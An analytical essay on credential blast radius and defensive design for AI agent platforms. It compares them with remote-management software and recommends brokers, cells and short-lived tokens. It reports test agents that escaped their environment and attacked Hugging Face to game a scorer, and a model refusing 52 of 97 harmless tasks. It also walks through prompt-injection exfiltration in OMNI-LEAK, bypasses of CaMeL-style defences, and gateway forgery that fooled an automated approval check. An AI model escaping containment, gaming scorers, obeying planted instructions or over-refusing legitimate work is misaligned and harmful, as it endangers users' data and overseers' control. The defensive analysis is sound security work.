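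Suppose a shop has one agent that answers emails and another that issues refunds. The shop values its mailbox at 2, its order records at 3 and its payment account at 10. The email agent holds only the mailbox credential, so its blast radius is 2 if we count only its own credentials. It can also ask the refund agent to pay a customer, and the refund agent has credentials for the order records and the payment account. Adding an arrow for that request raises the email agent's blast radius to 15. This is an upper limit, because the refund agent may refuse some requests.

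*Optimizing Credential Blast Radius Through Trust Boundaries and Delegation* (Taipale and Lainio, 2026) compares designs by estimated yearly loss, which is each component's blast radius multiplied by its chance of compromise, added up across all components. In one example with six services of equal value, one service has a 2% chance of compromise and another has a 1% chance. Each of these two supplies credentials to one further service, so compromising either exposes two services. The expected loss is 0.02 × 2 + 0.01 × 2, or 0.06 of a service. If a central issuer supplies every service directly, each risky service exposes only itself and the expected loss falls to 0.03. The example assumes that the central issuer is never compromised, so it shows the benefit of central issuing but not the risk.

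The calculation can only account for what is in the graph. Taipale and Lainio leave out attacks through software suppliers and any route that doesn't use credentials, so their graph would not have included the poisoned LiteLLM releases. An operator can add nodes for the update source and the backups.

### Reach by credential and reach by command

A thief can use a stolen credential from anywhere until its issuer cancels it. An attacker who can only send commands through a compromised component can no longer do so once defenders disconnect it, so it helps to label each arrow on the drawing as a credential or a command.

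OpenCode, which makes an AI coding tool, had a credential breach in October 2026. The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026) reports that it may have exposed keys belonging to 1.4% of the users of Console, where customers store keys for several model providers. *GPT、Claude余额一夜清空！OpenCode爆雷* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, describes one user who lost $400 and another who lost more than $1,700. The thieves could spend this money without sending further commands through OpenCode.

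The Kaseya attackers relied instead on commands, which the endpoint programs already obeyed.

AI agents can also pass on an attacker's commands as ordinary requests. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models a group of agents in which a compromise can spread through shared credentials and tools or through a request that another agent accepts. In the second case, the receiving agent has been persuaded to act without malfunctioning, and it uses its own permissions.

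The model treats these routes as independent. If one agent has a 10% chance of compromising another through a shared credential and a 20% chance of doing so by persuasion, the combined chance is 1 − (0.9 × 0.8), or 28%. Separating the credentials would only reduce it to 20%.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) proves that if each agent can pass on only part of its own permissions, an agent's blast radius never exceeds that of the agent that delegated to it. An attacker who compromises a sub-agent gets only the permissions passed to that sub-agent. This limit does not protect the top of the chain, where an orchestration platform often holds the permissions of every agent below it.

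### Fifty agents on one platform or in ten cells

The figures in this example are illustrative. A firm has 50 agents with 20 credentials each, and all 1,000 credentials are equally valuable. If one platform holds them all and has a 5% chance of compromise each year, the expected loss is 0.05 × 1,000, or 50 credentials a year. The firm would lose all 1,000 about once every 20 years and none in the other years.

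Now suppose the firm divides the platform into ten cells, each a self-contained division with its own credentials, administrators and workers. Each cell has five agents and 100 credentials. If every cell also has a 5% chance of compromise, the expected loss is 10 × 0.05 × 100, again 50 credentials, because each credential still has a 5% chance of being in a compromised cell. Taipale and Lainio show more generally that when all issuers are equally likely to be compromised, the expected loss from their compromise is the same however the services are divided among them.

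Splitting one platform into ten cells changes how the losses are spread. If each cell independently has a 5% chance of being compromised in a year, the chance that attackers compromise at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The chance of losing half the credentials or more is only about 1 in 16,000, and the chance of losing all of them is about 1 in 10 trillion.

In *Monoculture on the Back of the Envelope* (2005), the security specialist Dan Geer applied the same formula to a company with 5,000 computers. If each computer had a 1 in 7,200 chance of infection, there was a 50% chance that at least one would be infected. Geer assumed that one infection would then spread through the whole company, and cells are useful only if they prevent that spread.

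### Flaws that all the cells share

Ten cells built by one firm will probably run the same software. Suppose attackers have a 3% chance each year of exploiting a flaw that all ten share, and each cell has a separate 2% chance of being compromised in another way, such as through a stolen password. The expected loss is still about 50 credentials, but the chance of losing everything rises back to about 3%. The chance of any incident falls from 40% to 21%, because more of the losses happen together.

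This assumes that attackers who use the shared flaw hit every cell. They often miss most of the possible targets, as the Kaseya attackers did. Bruce Schneier (2010) notes in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* that the Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Computers with the same software can have different firewalls, antivirus programs and updates. But ten cells in one firm probably differ less than computers around the world do, so a shared flaw is more likely to affect them all.

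Cells can also share a weakness outside their own software. In an example from Taipale and Lainio, a payments service and an orders service accept credentials from a login service in another division. An attacker who compromises the login service can reach both services, even though the boundary between the divisions remains. If all ten cells accept the same company login, that login system needs its own node and an arrow to each cell.

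Using different software in each cell offers limited protection. Schneier argues that two products are little better than one and cost more to run well. The survey *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* (2014) cites a 1999 test in which even the two most different operating systems had a 9.7% exposure to common failures. The test shows that separately developed programs can fail in the same way, but it measured robustness rather than resistance to attack, so the figure is weak evidence of how many security flaws two products share.

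A different product may also be less secure. In simulations for *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (2021), Chen, Garcia-Lebron and colleagues found that diversity did not always improve the security of a whole network. The result depended heavily on how vulnerable each product was.

### When small teams patch worse

Ten cells need ten sets of updates, administrators and settings. If small teams run the cells less well and each cell's annual chance of compromise rises to 8%, the expected loss rises to 80 credentials a year (10 × 0.08 × 100). The chance of at least one incident a year rises to 57%.

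| Illustrative arrangement | Expected credentials lost per year | Chance of any incident | Chance of losing all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One platform, 5% | 50 | 5% | 5% |
| Ten cells, 5% each, independent | 50 | 40% | About 1 in 10 trillion |
| Ten cells, 3% common flaw and 2% separate | About 50 | 21% | About 3% |
| Ten cells, 8% each, independent | 80 | 57% | About 1 in 90 billion |
| Ten cells, 3% common flaw and 5% separate | Just under 80 | 42% | About 3% |

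The last row is probably closest to a firm that copies one installation ten times and leaves each team to maintain its own copy. Such a firm loses more on average than it would with one platform and still has a 3% chance of losing everything.

The rise to 8% is an assumption, but some increase is plausible because a far larger share of self-hosted N-central servers than of hosted ones was still unpatched the day after N-able released its first August hotfix.

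The chance of each cell being compromised could also fall, because attackers may put more effort into a platform with 1,000 credentials than into a cell with 100. Taipale and Lainio treat the chances of compromise as fixed, but they acknowledge that dividing the platform may change them. If the chance per cell fell to 3%, the total expected loss would be 30 credentials.

Dividing the platform can also lower the expected loss by separating riskier agents from the rest. Suppose the single platform has a 5% chance of compromise, and four of those five percentage points come from five agents that read messages from the public. The firm puts those agents and their 100 credentials in a separate cell. That cell has a 5% chance of compromise, and the platform with the other 900 credentials has a 1% chance. The expected loss falls from 50 credentials to 14 (5 + 9), a larger reduction than the firm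 would get by dividing the platform into ten equal parts.

Taipale and Lainio tested a similar idea on records from Train-Ticket, an application with 32 services. Grouping services by risk reduced the expected loss by up to 36% compared with one division, while grouping them only to keep delays short reduced it by about 12%. The risk figures were synthetic, and the test again assumed that nobody would compromise a central issuer. The test supports grouping by risk, but the percentages don't predict how much an agent platform would reduce its expected loss.

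### When a rare large loss is worse

The expected loss is the same whether a firm loses 1,000 credentials once or 100 on ten occasions. It is a reasonable measure if harm rises in proportion to the number lost, but harm often rises faster. A firm that loses one of ten cells can replace 100 credentials while the other nine cells keep working. If all its agents run on one platform, it has to replace 1,000 while they are all stopped, and it may not be able to trust the tool it would normally use for the repairs.

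Suppose harm grows with the square of the number of credentials lost, so that losing 100 causes 1 unit of harm and losing 1,000 causes 100 units. The single platform then has an expected harm of 5 units a year, compared with about 0.7 for ten independent cells at 5%. Even badly run cells at 8% have an expected harm of about 1.4 units. But with the 3% common flaw and 2% separate risks, expected harm is about 3.2 units, so most of the benefit of splitting the platform disappears. Removing common flaws therefore matters more here than making every cell as well run as the original platform.

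Frequent small losses are worse when every incident has a high fixed cost. A firm may have to hire investigators and notify customers whether it loses 100 credentials or 1,000. If each cell and the single platform had a 5% annual chance of compromise, ten cells would average one compromise every two years, and the single platform would average one every twenty.

Dividing a platform also increases the risk of theft if every cell holds the same secret. If all ten cells need the full customer list, an attacker can steal it from any of them, and the yearly chance of losing it rises from 5% to 40%. A firm should therefore divide the data and permissions as well as the software.

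The balance also depends on who bears the loss. A company may face the same 5% risk on a vendor's shared platform as on its own server. But if attackers compromise the vendor, all its customers lose their credentials together and compete for the same investigators. After the Kaseya attack, up to 1,500 businesses needed help at once. No single customer has much reason to pay to reduce that shared risk.

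### Enforcing rules in one place

A central server can enforce rules that a user's own software might ignore. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, make this argument for AI systems that several departments or customers share. These systems search documents by relevance, so a question from the finance department can bring up a confidential legal document because it matches the question well.

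In a client-run design, the user's application runs the agent's loop. It sends a question to the model, carries out the tool call the model selects and returns the result. A faulty or compromised application can skip the permission check, use a forbidden tool or carry one department's data into another's conversation. The server cannot enforce rules on steps it doesn't run. Arceo and Narsing therefore move the loop to the server, where the user decides what to ask but not how the search and tools operate.

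They tested four versions of the system with invented documents for three departments. The loop ran on either the client or the server, with or without a permission check on searches. In each version, they made 300 attempts to retrieve another department's documents and tried 90 prompt injections. With the check, none of the attempts or injections obtained another department's data. Without it, 98% to 100% of the retrieval attempts succeeded, as did 80% of the injections when the loop ran on the client and 62% when it ran on the server.

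The permission check stopped the leaks whether the loop ran on the client or the server, because the test client always used it. A good reason to run the loop on the server is that a compromised client could skip the check. But doing so added about three seconds per request and roughly halved the number of requests the system could handle under heavy load, while the check took about 19 milliseconds. Arceo and Narsing say the client-run design remains practical where all the users are trusted.

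They also exclude a compromised server and a malicious operator from their analysis. Their results show that a central server can protect departments from one another's software, but they don't cover an attacker taking over the server, which is how the RMM attacks worked.

A firm can get much of this protection without sending every action through one server. In *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem*, Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026) agree that an agent can't reliably police itself, because an attacker may manipulate the same model that is supposed to apply the rules. They propose a central control plane that writes the rules and a "sidecar", a small program that runs next to each agent and enforces them. The control plane takes no part in individual decisions. The idea comes from computer networks, where a central controller can set rules for many switches to apply.

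This design keeps control of the rules separate from the credentials. An attacker who took over the control plane could still send looser rules to every sidecar, so the design limits what an attacker can reach with stolen credentials more than what they can reach by issuing commands. Tran and colleagues place the control plane in a trusted zone that agents cannot reach, which protects it from the agents but not necessarily from a flaw like those in N-central.

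*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a central gateway as simpler to operate and audit, but also as a single point of failure. It also warns that a gateway can enforce rules only on the calls it observes. The gateway therefore has no control over what an agent does inside a sandbox that runs code.

### Revocation, logs and outages

When an employee leaves or an agent misbehaves, an administrator of a central platform can withdraw access everywhere at once. With separate control planes, someone has to make the same change in each one. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) warns that when regions have their own control planes, a withdrawn permission can remain active in some of them for a while. An agent could keep using that permission.

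However, central revocation works best against a rogue agent or user, and less well when the platform itself is compromised. Deleting the platform's copy of a provider key does not disable a stolen copy. After the OpenCode breach, Anthropic cancelled the Claude keys it suspected had leaked, according to 新智元. An intruder who controls the platform may also lock out its administrators, as Huntress suspects happened in the Kaseya attack.

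A single set of logs makes it easier to follow an agent from one service to another. But if the only copy is on the platform, an intruder may delete it, or the server may discard it, as N-central did before Huntress could examine the September break-in. Separate cells can still send their logs to one place, so easier tracing is a better argument for central logging than for central credentials.

Central control also creates a risk of outages. *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (2026) simulated a control plane with a 0.5% chance of failure each month and found about 2.8 times as many incidents during outages. Even if every outage lasted a whole month, the average number of incidents would rise by less than 1%. This suggests that outages matter mainly because the incidents happen all at once, as they do in a compromise, though the simulation's simplified outage model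 makes it weak evidence about real hospitals.

### One expert team or many

A skilled team can usually configure and patch one system better than many small teams can look after their own. Schneier co-wrote a well-known warning about uniform software in 2003, but by 2010 he argued that experts can make one system far more secure than less skilled staff can make two.

*Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Fred Schneider, 2008) reports on a workshop about the US Air Force's plan to run nearly identical software on its desktop computers. Participants distinguished administrators' configuration mistakes from flaws in the software itself. Using a single configuration built by experts reduces configuration mistakes but makes software flaws more damaging, because one flaw affects every computer. The report recommended going ahead with the plan because participants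 believed configuration mistakes were the main danger, though they had no data to confirm this. It also recommended making small random changes to each copy of the software so that the same attack would not work on all of them.

The attacks on AI platforms involve both security mistakes and product flaws. LiteLLM's October compromise began with a key that nobody had revoked and a token with far too many permissions, mistakes that a careful central team might have prevented. The flaws in n8n's sandbox were in the product itself, so expert configuration would have helped less. Orchestration platforms also share a weakness that the workshop warned about in software that runs many servers on one machine. It called such software a "high-payoff compromise" because an attacker who controls it controls all the servers.

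Some evidence from real organisations favours central management. Liu, Huang and Lucas (2020), in *Centralized IT Decision Making and Cybersecurity Breaches*, studied 504 US higher-education institutions over four years. Those that made IT decisions more centrally had fewer breaches, and the difference was larger where computer systems were more varied.

The study found an association, so other differences between the institutions may explain part of it. It also examined the likelihood of breaches, whereas the main danger of a single platform is the size of the loss. Finally, it looked at who made the decisions, not at where the credentials were, so a university with one security team and many separate systems could count as centralized even if an attacker who broke into one system could not reach the others.

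## Which risks of agent platforms are absent from remote management tools?

Agent platforms carry three risks that have no close equivalent in RMM software. An attacker can turn an AI agent against its owner without breaking into anything, by planting text where the agent will read it. An attacker who controls an AI gateway can forge a model's answers. An agent may also exceed its task with no attacker involved. Agent platforms could be safer in other respects, because many agents need far fewer rights than an endpoint program, but several of the platforms that attackers broke into in 2026 had given up that advantage.

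| Difference | RMM software | Agent platforms | Greater risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can act as an order | Commands from the server | Commands, and any text a model reads | Agent platforms |
| Relays between the model and the agent | None | A gateway can change what each receives | Agent platforms |
| Behaviour when a step fails | The script stops or reports an error | The agent may look for another way | Agent platforms |
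| Rights needed | Control of the whole computer | Often access to a few services | RMM software |
| Life of the component that does the work | Stays installed between jobs | Can last for one job | RMM software |
| Life of the access | Permanent | Can last for minutes | RMM software |
| Response to a harmful order | Runs it | The model may refuse | RMM software |

### Text that acts as a command

An AI agent that reads a document containing the words "email the payroll file to this address" might send the email. If a technician uses N-central to copy the same document to 300 laptops, no program on them will do so. n8n's public forms once had a similar weakness, an example of what Cohen and Fogel call trust laundering. n8n could fix it by removing an unnecessary step, but an agent that answers emails can't skip reading them.

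In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) tested how far one planted message could go. They built a system around an orchestrator, an agent that divides up a user's request and delegates the parts to other agents. One of those agents searched a staff database and another sent emails. The database had a public table of employees' departments and a private table of Social Security numbers, which only privileged users could access. When anyone else used the system, the database agent could not open the private table or see that it existed.

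This control stopped an attacker from getting the numbers by asking for them. The attacker instead wrote instructions into a department name in the public table and waited for a privileged user to ask an ordinary question, such as which department Mark works in. The database agent read the instructions while looking for the answer. Because it was working with the privileged user's rights, it could fetch the private numbers. It returned them to the orchestrator with a request to email them, and the orchestrator had the email agent send them to the attacker.

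The access control worked as intended throughout, since the person asking was entitled to see the data. But it did not check who had written the instructions.

The researchers wrote ten planted messages, each with one version that used knowledge of the database's layout and one that did not. They combined these with five ordinary questions and three database sizes, and ran each combination ten times, for 3,000 runs per model. They counted an attack as successful only if the correct data reached the attacker's address.

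| Model | Successful attacks, layout known | Successful attacks, layout unknown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1 in 4 to 1 in 6 | 1 in 7 to 1 in 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 in 9 to 1 in 17 | 1 in 14 to 1 in 20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1 in 17 to 1 in 23 | 1 in 34 to 1 in 56 |
| o4-mini | One success in 1,500 runs | None |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | None | None |

The ranges cover the three database sizes, which made little difference. Hiding the layout from the attacker helped somewhat with GPT-4.1 and only slightly with Gemini.

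Claude Sonnet 4's perfect score did not carry over to versions of the test without an email agent. In those, the planted message asked for the private numbers to go into the public table instead, and when the attacker knew the layout, this worked about once in every 9 to 15 attempts. Naik and colleagues suspect that Claude resisted the email attack because Anthropic had trained it to recognise signs of phishing, such as a strange email address, but they did not test this.

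They also warn that even a success rate of 1 in 500 could expose a 100-person company's data within five days. That is too pessimistic for most companies, because it assumes that everyone asks about one question a day, every question retrieves the planted text, and everyone has access to the private table. Staff might also notice the attacks, which often spoiled the answers to ordinary questions. With the largest database, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 92% to about 62%. But the attacker needs only one success, and the planted text stays in the database until someone finds it.

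### Do newer models and protections solve this?

Newer models resist this attack better, though not all do. Kachuee, Htut and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the OMNI-LEAK test in *MAS-Guard* and scored each attack from 0% (no exposure) to 100% (a complete leak). GPT-5.6-Terra averaged 0.1% and Grok-4.3 averaged 16.3%.

However, GPT-5.6-Terra did much worse on other tests of multi-agent systems. In one, which spreads malicious instructions from agent to agent, 24% of attacks succeeded. In another, private information leaked in 23% of cases. A model's good result against one published attack therefore doesn't reliably predict how it will handle others.

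A weaker model can also undermine a stronger one. When Naik and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 as the orchestrator and GPT-4.1 mini for the other agents, the attack succeeded at rates between 1 in 16 and 1 in 6. GPT-4.1 mini paraphrased the planted instruction, so the suspicious wording never reached Claude. The attack rarely worked when the models were swapped. An operator with one strong model to assign may do better to use it for the agent that reads outside text than for the orchestrator.

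Agents that are protected separately can still pass attacks to one another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) studied CaMeL, a defence that divides an agent's work between two models. One plans the agent's actions before it receives any outside text, and the other reads that text but has no tools. The researchers gave CaMeL to an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, and asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. An instruction planted in the database did not change what the first two agents did. But the orchestrator then included the database text in its message to the notification agent, which treated the whole message as a trusted request and also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

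Peters-Gill and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that in any hierarchy of two or more agents with one untrusted source of data, at least one user request lets outside text change the system's plan, even if every agent is protected individually. They propose keeping instructions and outside data in separate channels whenever one agent calls another.

The researchers tested this on five models with 949 planted attacks each. Without CaMeL, the attacks' success rate ranged from 0% for GPT-5.5 and 1.5% for Claude Fable 5 to 36% for GPT-4.1. CaMeL on each agent reduced the average from 12.9% to 0.2%, and the separate channels reduced it to zero. The researchers caution that these were standard attacks, and that an attacker who adapts to a model might still succeed. On a separate set of professional tasks, the protection lowered the completion rate by about 14 percentage points even for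 the two strongest models.

Fixed rules about which agent may contact which are cheaper to run than checks by a separate model, but they prevent far fewer failures. In Kachuee and colleagues' tests, rules on routes, message formats and capabilities reduced GPT-5.6-Terra's overall failure rate only from 27.1% to 26.4%. Adding checks in which a separate model read the messages and tool use brought it down to 4.8%. The rules probably have little effect because a planted instruction usually travels by a permitted route. MAS-Guard assumes that nobody has compromised the orchestration layer, so it offers no protection against the kind of takeover that MSPs suffered in the Kaseya attack.

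The orchestrator remains the most damaging agent to misdirect. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested a six-agent system in which malicious instructions passed between agents succeeded 31% of the time. Attacks through the orchestrator succeeded 28% of the time but caused more harm, because the orchestrator decides which agent does each job. A misdirected orchestrator could, for example, give compliance-sensitive work to a coding agent without compliance checks.

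### Forged answers from the gateway

Many agents send their requests to a model through a gateway. The model's answer may contain a tool call, which is a request for the agent to run a command or use a service. The agent's connection to the gateway and the gateway's connection to the model are encrypted separately. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) points out that the gateway therefore holds every prompt, answer and tool result in readable form while it handles the request.

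One risk is that someone reroutes requests meant for a model provider. Until August 2026, a flaw in LiteLLM let any logged-in user send such a request to their own server instead. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026) explains that LiteLLM attached its provider key to the redirected request. An employee with only a virtual key could therefore obtain the real key it was supposed to protect. GitHub rates the flaw as moderate, which seems low for a gateway whose main purpose is to protect those keys.

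The other danger is that an attacker changes the model's replies. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* describes three flaws, all fixed by late April 2026, that together let an ordinary user take over the gateway server. The researchers then demonstrated an attack on a developer using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, through the compromised gateway. When the developer typed "hello", the gateway replaced the model's reply with a forged tool call. Claude Code ran it on the developer's computer, which gave the researchers remote control of the machine.

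A safety check is of little use if the attacker controls the connection it depends on. Claude Code was in a mode where an automated check, rather than the developer, approves each tool call. That check also went through the gateway, so the researchers were able to alter the information it received and make the call look acceptable. They then removed the traces from the next request to the model.

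Prompt injection works only if the model follows the injected instructions, and a well-trained model may refuse. An attacker who forges the model's answer at the gateway avoids this obstacle, because the model takes no part in the decision. The result is much like a harmful job from a hijacked RMM server, except that nobody set up the gateway to issue commands. Even a gateway that holds only model keys can be used to command agents, so a blast-radius graph needs an arrow from the gateway to every agent that uses it.

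### The study of 428 routers

Obsidian Security's attack was a demonstration, but there is also evidence of real tampering by LLM routers, which do the same job as a gateway but are often run by strangers who resell access to models. *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou et al., 2026) tested 28 paid routers from online shops and 400 free ones from public communities by sending an agent's requests through each, along with decoy credentials.

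| Behaviour | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted malicious code into tool calls | 1 | 8 |
| Used a decoy Amazon cloud credential | 0 | 17 |
| Emptied a decoy cryptocurrency wallet | 0 | 1 |

About 2% of the routers inserted malicious code. Only one of these was a paid router, so the study can't show whether paid routers are safer.

The true share could be higher, since two of the nine routers hid their behavior. According to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*, one changed commands only after 50 requests, and another targeted sessions in which the agent ran commands without asking for approval. A customer who tried the first router briefly, or the second with approvals switched on, would have seen nothing unusual.

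The figure is also weak evidence about a company that runs its own gateway. The study left out enterprise services. The free routers mostly used two open-source templates, and many of the routers came from Chinese-language marketplaces. A company's gateway has the same technical power over its traffic, but its operator has no reason to steal from its own staff, so the main danger is an intruder.

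Honest routers can still expose their users. Resellers often buy access from other resellers, and a user chooses only the first router in the chain. Liu and colleagues set up poorly secured routers as decoys, which soon received other people's traffic, including 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, that contained 99 credentials. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was running tool calls without asking for approval. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) finds that malicious routers are particularly effective in this setting.

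None of the four agent programs in the study, including Claude Code and Codex, could tell whether a tool call was the one the model had produced. The researchers want providers to sign their answers so that agents can check them, but knew of no major provider that did so. Signing would help more here than it did against the SolarWinds malware, because a router changes the answer after it leaves the provider. Signing would not stop a router from copying the keys and documents that pass through it. *Toward Trustworthy LLM Router Ecosystems* argues that detection alone can't solve the problem and that any workable defence must also suit the commercial interests of router operators.

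### Agents that exceed their task

An AI agent can also do harm that neither its operator nor an attacker intended. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that in July 2026, models it was testing for hacking ability, with some safeguards removed, escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that about 700 agents took part and that OpenAI did not notice for about a week. According to the same article, outside researchers found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how an automated scorer worked so that they could trick it.

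The agent that copied WorkOS's sales records in October had also escaped from a test of its hacking ability, so both cases are weak evidence of how often an agent that handles refunds would do anything similar. They still matter to platform operators. An RMM script that lacks permission for a step fails, and a technician decides what to do next. An agent may instead keep looking for a way to reach its goal, and a forgotten credential with broad rights could provide one. An agent's blast radius is therefore worth knowing even if no intruder ever gets in.

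### Where agent platforms could be safer

RMM software needs control of the whole machine. A vendor can restrict who can issue commands, but an endpoint program that couldn't change system settings would be of little use to an MSP.

Most office tasks don't need as much control as remote management tools have. An agent that handles refunds needs to search orders, issue payments up to a limit and reply to customers. If those permissions are narrow, an attacker who takes over the agent can issue fraudulent refunds but can't install software on anyone's laptop.

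Coding agents are the main exception. Their tools often run on the developer's own computer and can execute commands and install software. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* notes that a tool call therefore has the same authority as the developer. In the 401 Codex sessions without approvals, users had also given up the chance to stop a harmful command. Those users had cheap or free resold access and may be less careful than most, but 91% is still a high share.

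Some platforms also have broader rights than they need. LiteLLM's agent platform, for example, could have used a narrower GitHub token than the owner's. Even a careful MSP can't narrow an endpoint program's rights this way.

A platform can also create a worker for a single job and delete it afterwards, along with any cryptocurrency miner or extra login key that an intruder has added. An MSP can't do the same with a client's laptop. Platforms vary in how much they do this. Zapier and Retool can run users' code in separate environments, but the workers in n8n's recommended set-up stay running between jobs. In the Kestra case, deleting the worker would not have protected the credentials in the neighbouring containers.

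Disposable workers also do not protect the control plane. If an intruder alters the template a platform uses to create workers, much as the RAGFlow attackers altered the application, every new worker starts compromised.

Credentials can be short-lived too. If a token expires after ten minutes, a thief who finds it in a log the next day can't use it. The incidents of 2025 and 2026 mostly involved credentials that lasted much longer. LiteLLM's master key still worked 136 days after an employee published it. Short lifetimes help less while the intruder is still inside, because the platform keeps issuing new tokens.

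Finally, a model can refuse instructions. In the OMNI-LEAK test, Claude Sonnet 4 often recognised the planted text as malicious and answered the user's question without obeying it. No endpoint program would do that. But refusals are hard to tune. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, perhaps because it recognised a well-known security test. An operator whose agents refuse half their work will be tempted to switch to a more obedient model.

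The known breaches probably make current practice look worse than it is. Intruders may also have broken into platforms with narrow permissions and short-lived tokens, but they would have found little to steal, so the operators would have had little to announce.

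## How can a platform be divided to limit the damage?

An operator can limit the damage from a break-in by taking credentials out of the orchestrator, isolating the workers and dividing the agents into cells. Something outside the orchestrator must help enforce these divisions, because otherwise an intruder who controls the orchestrator can request anything its agents are allowed to use.

The hypothetical firm with 50 agents and 1,000 credentials illustrates what each measure adds. At first, it runs a single platform where the orchestrator and every worker can decrypt all the stored credentials, as in n8n's recommended set-up. An intruder in the orchestrator or any worker can copy all 1,000 credentials, and an intruder in the orchestrator can also command all 50 agents.

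### Keep the management interface off the public internet

Administrators can connect to the platform through a virtual private network (VPN), which admits only approved users and devices. Customers' messages still arrive over the internet, but they go to a separate server that can only add jobs to the queue.

Hiding the login screen would probably have stopped or delayed the three break-ins that Microsoft investigated, since the attackers very likely came in through exposed applications. It might not have stopped the Kaseya attack, because those attackers posed as endpoint programs, which have to reach the server from clients' offices. After the attack, CISA also advised MSPs to limit RMM connections to known pairs of internet addresses. That covers endpoint programs too, but it is hard to apply to laptops that move between networks.

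The main drawbacks are inconvenience for administrators and a VPN that needs its own security updates. The measure also works only if nobody makes an exception. WorkOS lost its sales records through an internal tool that was on the public internet.

A private interface doesn't help against an intruder who is already on the private network, or against instructions planted in an email. An attacker outside the network can also sometimes reach internal systems through a public server, by getting it to fetch a web address the attacker supplies. In the RAGFlow case, Microsoft saw the server fetch an address that the attacker had supplied.

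This measure lowers the firm's chance of a break-in, but an intruder who gets in still reaches all 1,000 credentials. If attacks on the exposed interface account for three of the five percentage points of yearly risk, the chance falls to 2% and the expected loss falls from 50 credentials a year to 20.

### Move the credentials to a broker

A broker is a separate service that holds credentials and uses them for the agents. To pay a customer, the refund agent's worker sends the broker the order number and the amount. The broker adds the payment credential, sends the request to the payment provider and returns the result, so the worker never has the credential. Some brokers instead issue a temporary token, which the worker presents directly to the payment provider.

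After their work on n8n, Cohen and Fogel recommend running users' code in one process and managing credentials in another, with a narrow, authenticated channel between them. With this separation, code that escaped from n8n's old sandbox would have found no encryption key to read. A broker could also have helped at Railway, where the workflow engine's records of past jobs contained customers' secrets. If the broker had made the calls, the records would not have needed to contain those secrets.

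A secret store gives less protection than a broker. Microsoft advises operators to keep provider keys in a managed secret store instead of in environment variables, where the LiteLLM intruders looked first. This removes the easiest route to the keys, but an intruder who can run commands in the gateway can still fetch any key that the gateway can.

The broker also has to control where each credential goes. LiteLLM's redirect flaw and Cohen and Fogel's test on n8n both exposed keys by sending requests to an attacker's server. A safer broker sends each credential only to a preset address, which only the broker's own administrators can change.

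A broker adds a step to every request, and someone has to build a connection to each outside service. If the broker fails, all 50 agents stop. The broker also becomes the most valuable target in the firm, because an intruder who takes it over gets all 1,000 credentials. But it is easier to protect than the orchestrator, because it runs no users' code and has far fewer functions.

With a broker in place, an intruder in the firm's orchestrator can still use all 1,000 credentials through the broker but can no longer copy them. Once the firm discovers the break-in, it can therefore end the intruder's access to every service at once by disconnecting the orchestrator.

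### Issue credentials for one job

The broker can issue a token that covers one job and expires within minutes, but it must first verify which program is requesting the token. Many systems do this with workload identity, where the system that starts a program gives it a short-lived, signed statement of its identity. This avoids a stored password, which would be another secret to steal.

The broker then uses token exchange, which replaces one token with another that has narrower rights. A 2020 internet standard defines the process. A refund might go as follows.

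1. The host starts a worker for the refund agent and gives it a signed identity valid for a few minutes.
2. The worker presents this identity to the broker. If an employee requested the job, the worker also presents a token that represents the employee.
3. The broker checks the signatures and looks up what the refund agent may do.
4. It issues a token that works only with the order and payment systems and expires after ten minutes.
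5. Each service checks the token before it acts. The new token can name both the employee and the agent, so the service's records show who was acting for whom.

If LiteLLM's agent platform had given each job its own token instead of using the owner's, an attacker who copied a job's token could have accessed only one repository for a few minutes. By contrast, the attackers who stole Drift's tokens used them over ten days in August 2025.

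Some services accept only permanent keys, not short-lived tokens, so the broker has to keep those keys and make the calls itself. Long jobs must renew their tokens, and an outage at the broker interrupts work within minutes.

Suppose the firm runs 60 jobs an hour, each lasting ten minutes and needing two credentials. On average ten jobs are running at once, so there are 20 valid tokens. A thief who copies them all and leaves has 20 tokens that soon expire, instead of 1,000 credentials that keep working.

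### Give the broker rules of its own

An intruder who keeps access to the orchestrator can start new jobs. If the intruder creates a refund job, the host starts a genuine worker with a genuine identity, and the broker issues a valid token. When that token expires, the intruder starts another job. Short token lifetimes and signed identities therefore don't protect the firm if the broker treats every job from the orchestrator as legitimate.

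The broker needs evidence that the orchestrator can't create. For a refund, it could check the order system to see whether the customer paid and whether the shop has already refunded them. For a job that an employee requested, it could require the employee's login token. Scheduled overnight jobs have no employee to supply a token, so the broker has to rely on tighter limits, such as a maximum payment or a fixed list of recipients.

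Instructions in an agent's prompt cannot replace these rules. *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Amazon's cloud business AWS and the security training organisation SANS call such instructions suggestions and recommend "default-deny", which means refusing anything that a rule does not explicitly allow. A model can misread an instruction or follow a planted one, but a broker with a £50 limit refuses a £500 payment whatever the model has read.

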